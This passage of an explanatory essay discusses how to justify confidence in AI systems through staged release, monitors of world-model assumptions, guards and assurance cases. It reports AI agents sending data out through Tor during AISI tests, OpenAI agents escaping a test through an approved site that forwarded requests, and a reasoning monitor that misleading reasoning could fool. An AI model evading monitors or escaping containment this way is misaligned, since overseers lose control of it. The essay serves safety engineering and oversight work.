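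Suppose a system's first 1,000 uses pass without a failure and the next stage will bring the total to 10,000. By the same reasoning as the even-odds result, for an observer with no other evidence, the chance that the next 9,000 uses also pass without a failure is 1,000/10,000, or 10 percent. Developers who expand use tenfold at each stage should therefore plan for a failure at nearly every stage. Expanding this way is acceptable only if people will notice the failure, survive it and have time to repair the system.

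Each stage also has to resemble the next. A good record of suggesting recipes is evidence that the same system can be released to a million more cooks, but not that it can be trusted with a company's passwords. AISI ran into this problem with its own tests. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier AI models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as newer models became more capable.

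Developers also need to leave a system unchanged long enough to collect evidence about it. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers build trust in a machine by making small improvements and keeping each one in service until it has a convincing record. They add that this works less well for complex software, because in some large systems a repair eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good. A company that replaces its AI model every few months may never collect enough evidence about one model before moving to the next.

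Staged release therefore suits everyday uses of AI quite well, but it protects much less well against dangers that appear only at the last stage, when the AI system is given powers or opportunities it has not had before.

### Watching the assumptions

Engineers can also monitor a world model's assumptions and switch to a backup when one fails, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose. Let ε be the certified risk, *b* the chance that an assumption fails, and *m* the chance that the monitor or the backup then fails to prevent harm. The overall risk is at most:

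> ε + *b* × *m*

Without a monitor, the cautious approach is to set *m* to 1, which counts every broken assumption as a failure. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this as a minimum. For the chemical tank, the certified risk of an overflow was 0.5 percent a month. If an assumption fails in 1 percent of months, the total monthly risk without a monitor is at most 1.5 percent. A monitor and backup that work 98 percent of the time reduce this limit to 0.52 percent.

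Justifying the 98 percent is the hard part. A flow meter and a second valve, both in the inlet pipe, work well if the first valve sticks open, but they can't detect or stop a hose running into the top of the tank. A float switch near the top of the tank would detect the rising level whatever the cause, and a large enough emergency drain could stop the rise.

The list of assumptions may be incomplete, so it helps to monitor the harm itself as well as the listed assumptions. To do this, people must be able to measure the harm, get some warning before it is complete, and have a backup that works against causes nobody has thought of. An overflowing tank meets these conditions, but a message that persuades somebody to do something dangerous might meet none of them.

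In July AISI had an alarm that worked a little like the float switch. Its security team, which monitored the institute's systems for unusual traffic, noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour. But some of the agents' actions dated back three days, and an agent that had not used Tor might have continued for longer. AISI is now introducing monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

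Monitors that read an AI model's reasoning can fail when that reasoning wrongly presents the model's actions as acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found this weakness in one of its monitors, which would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident.

Developers may also use one AI model to monitor another, which helps much less if both make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli showed how hard it is to rule this out. Suppose two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead fail together once in ten million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years and probably never see it. Two AI models trained on much the same text may be much less independent than these two programs.

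### Proof, tests and experience together

Bloomfield and Rushby don't think anyone can currently justify great confidence in an AI component by itself. They would surround it with simpler systems, which they call guards, that check its behaviour and step in when necessary. They aim for strong evidence about the whole system while assuming very little about the AI. Developers would set out the evidence and reasoning in an assurance case, a written argument that an independent reviewer can examine.

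A committee of the US National Academies recommended much the same for ordinary software. It said developers should state exactly what they claim about the software and what they assume about its environment, then support the claims with both tests and analysis. The committee thought testing alone would rarely justify very high confidence, but it insisted on extensive tests even for software with a proof of correctness, because the proof's assumptions may be wrong.

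A bank might use an AI agent that writes code and must never contact outsiders. Engineers could place a small conventional program, a gate, between the agent and the internet, and prove that it passes requests only to ten approved addresses. Tests on the bank's own network might then reveal a setting that lets traffic bypass the gate. The engineers might also learn from records of daily use that one of the approved sites forwards requests elsewhere, which is roughly how OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July.

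In this example, each kind of evidence covers something the others could miss. The argument also barely depends on the agent's good behaviour, so it matters much less whether the agent can recognise a test. But the claim is narrow and doesn't cover the code the agent writes for the bank, which might itself be dangerous.

Guards are harder to build when they have to interpret a complicated scene. A self-driving car's guard must locate other vehicles, which may require AI. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting simpler or different guards around that guard, until the outermost are conventional software that engineers can analyse fully. This works if the outer guards can prevent the harm with much less information. A simple device can stop a slow robot that touches something, but it may not be able to detect that an AI medical adviser has recommended the wrong drug.

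A proof can justify confidence in a system over a much longer period than testing can. Suppose engineers are 90 percent confident that all the assumptions behind a proof are true, and the proof shows that the system never fails if they are. The engineers can then be at least 90 percent confident that the system will never fail. By comparison, an observer who knew only that the system had run for a year without failure would give it a 10 percent chance of lasting another nine years. Littlewood and Strigini regard evidence about the probability that a system is perfect as especially useful for systems with long lives.

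The remaining 10 percent doubt is far too much for a dangerous system. Experience reduces part of it, because each year without a failure makes it less likely that a false assumption is causing frequent failures. But experience does almost nothing to rule out a false assumption that matters only in a situation that hasn't happened yet.

The figure of 90 percent would also need evidence to support it. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Developers who wanted to combine proofs with tests would need such records for systems like their own. Without them, they would be combining a measured failure rate with a guess, and the guess might determine most of the answer.

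Bloomfield and Rushby accept that learning from failures is no use when a failure is irreversible. For such systems, they suggest learning from early warnings and near misses, so that people can impose controls before the technology reaches a critical stage. The July incident was a near miss of this kind, and it changed how AISI runs its tests. But this approach works only if a milder version of the danger appears first and somebody notices it, as the maintainer who refused the code did.
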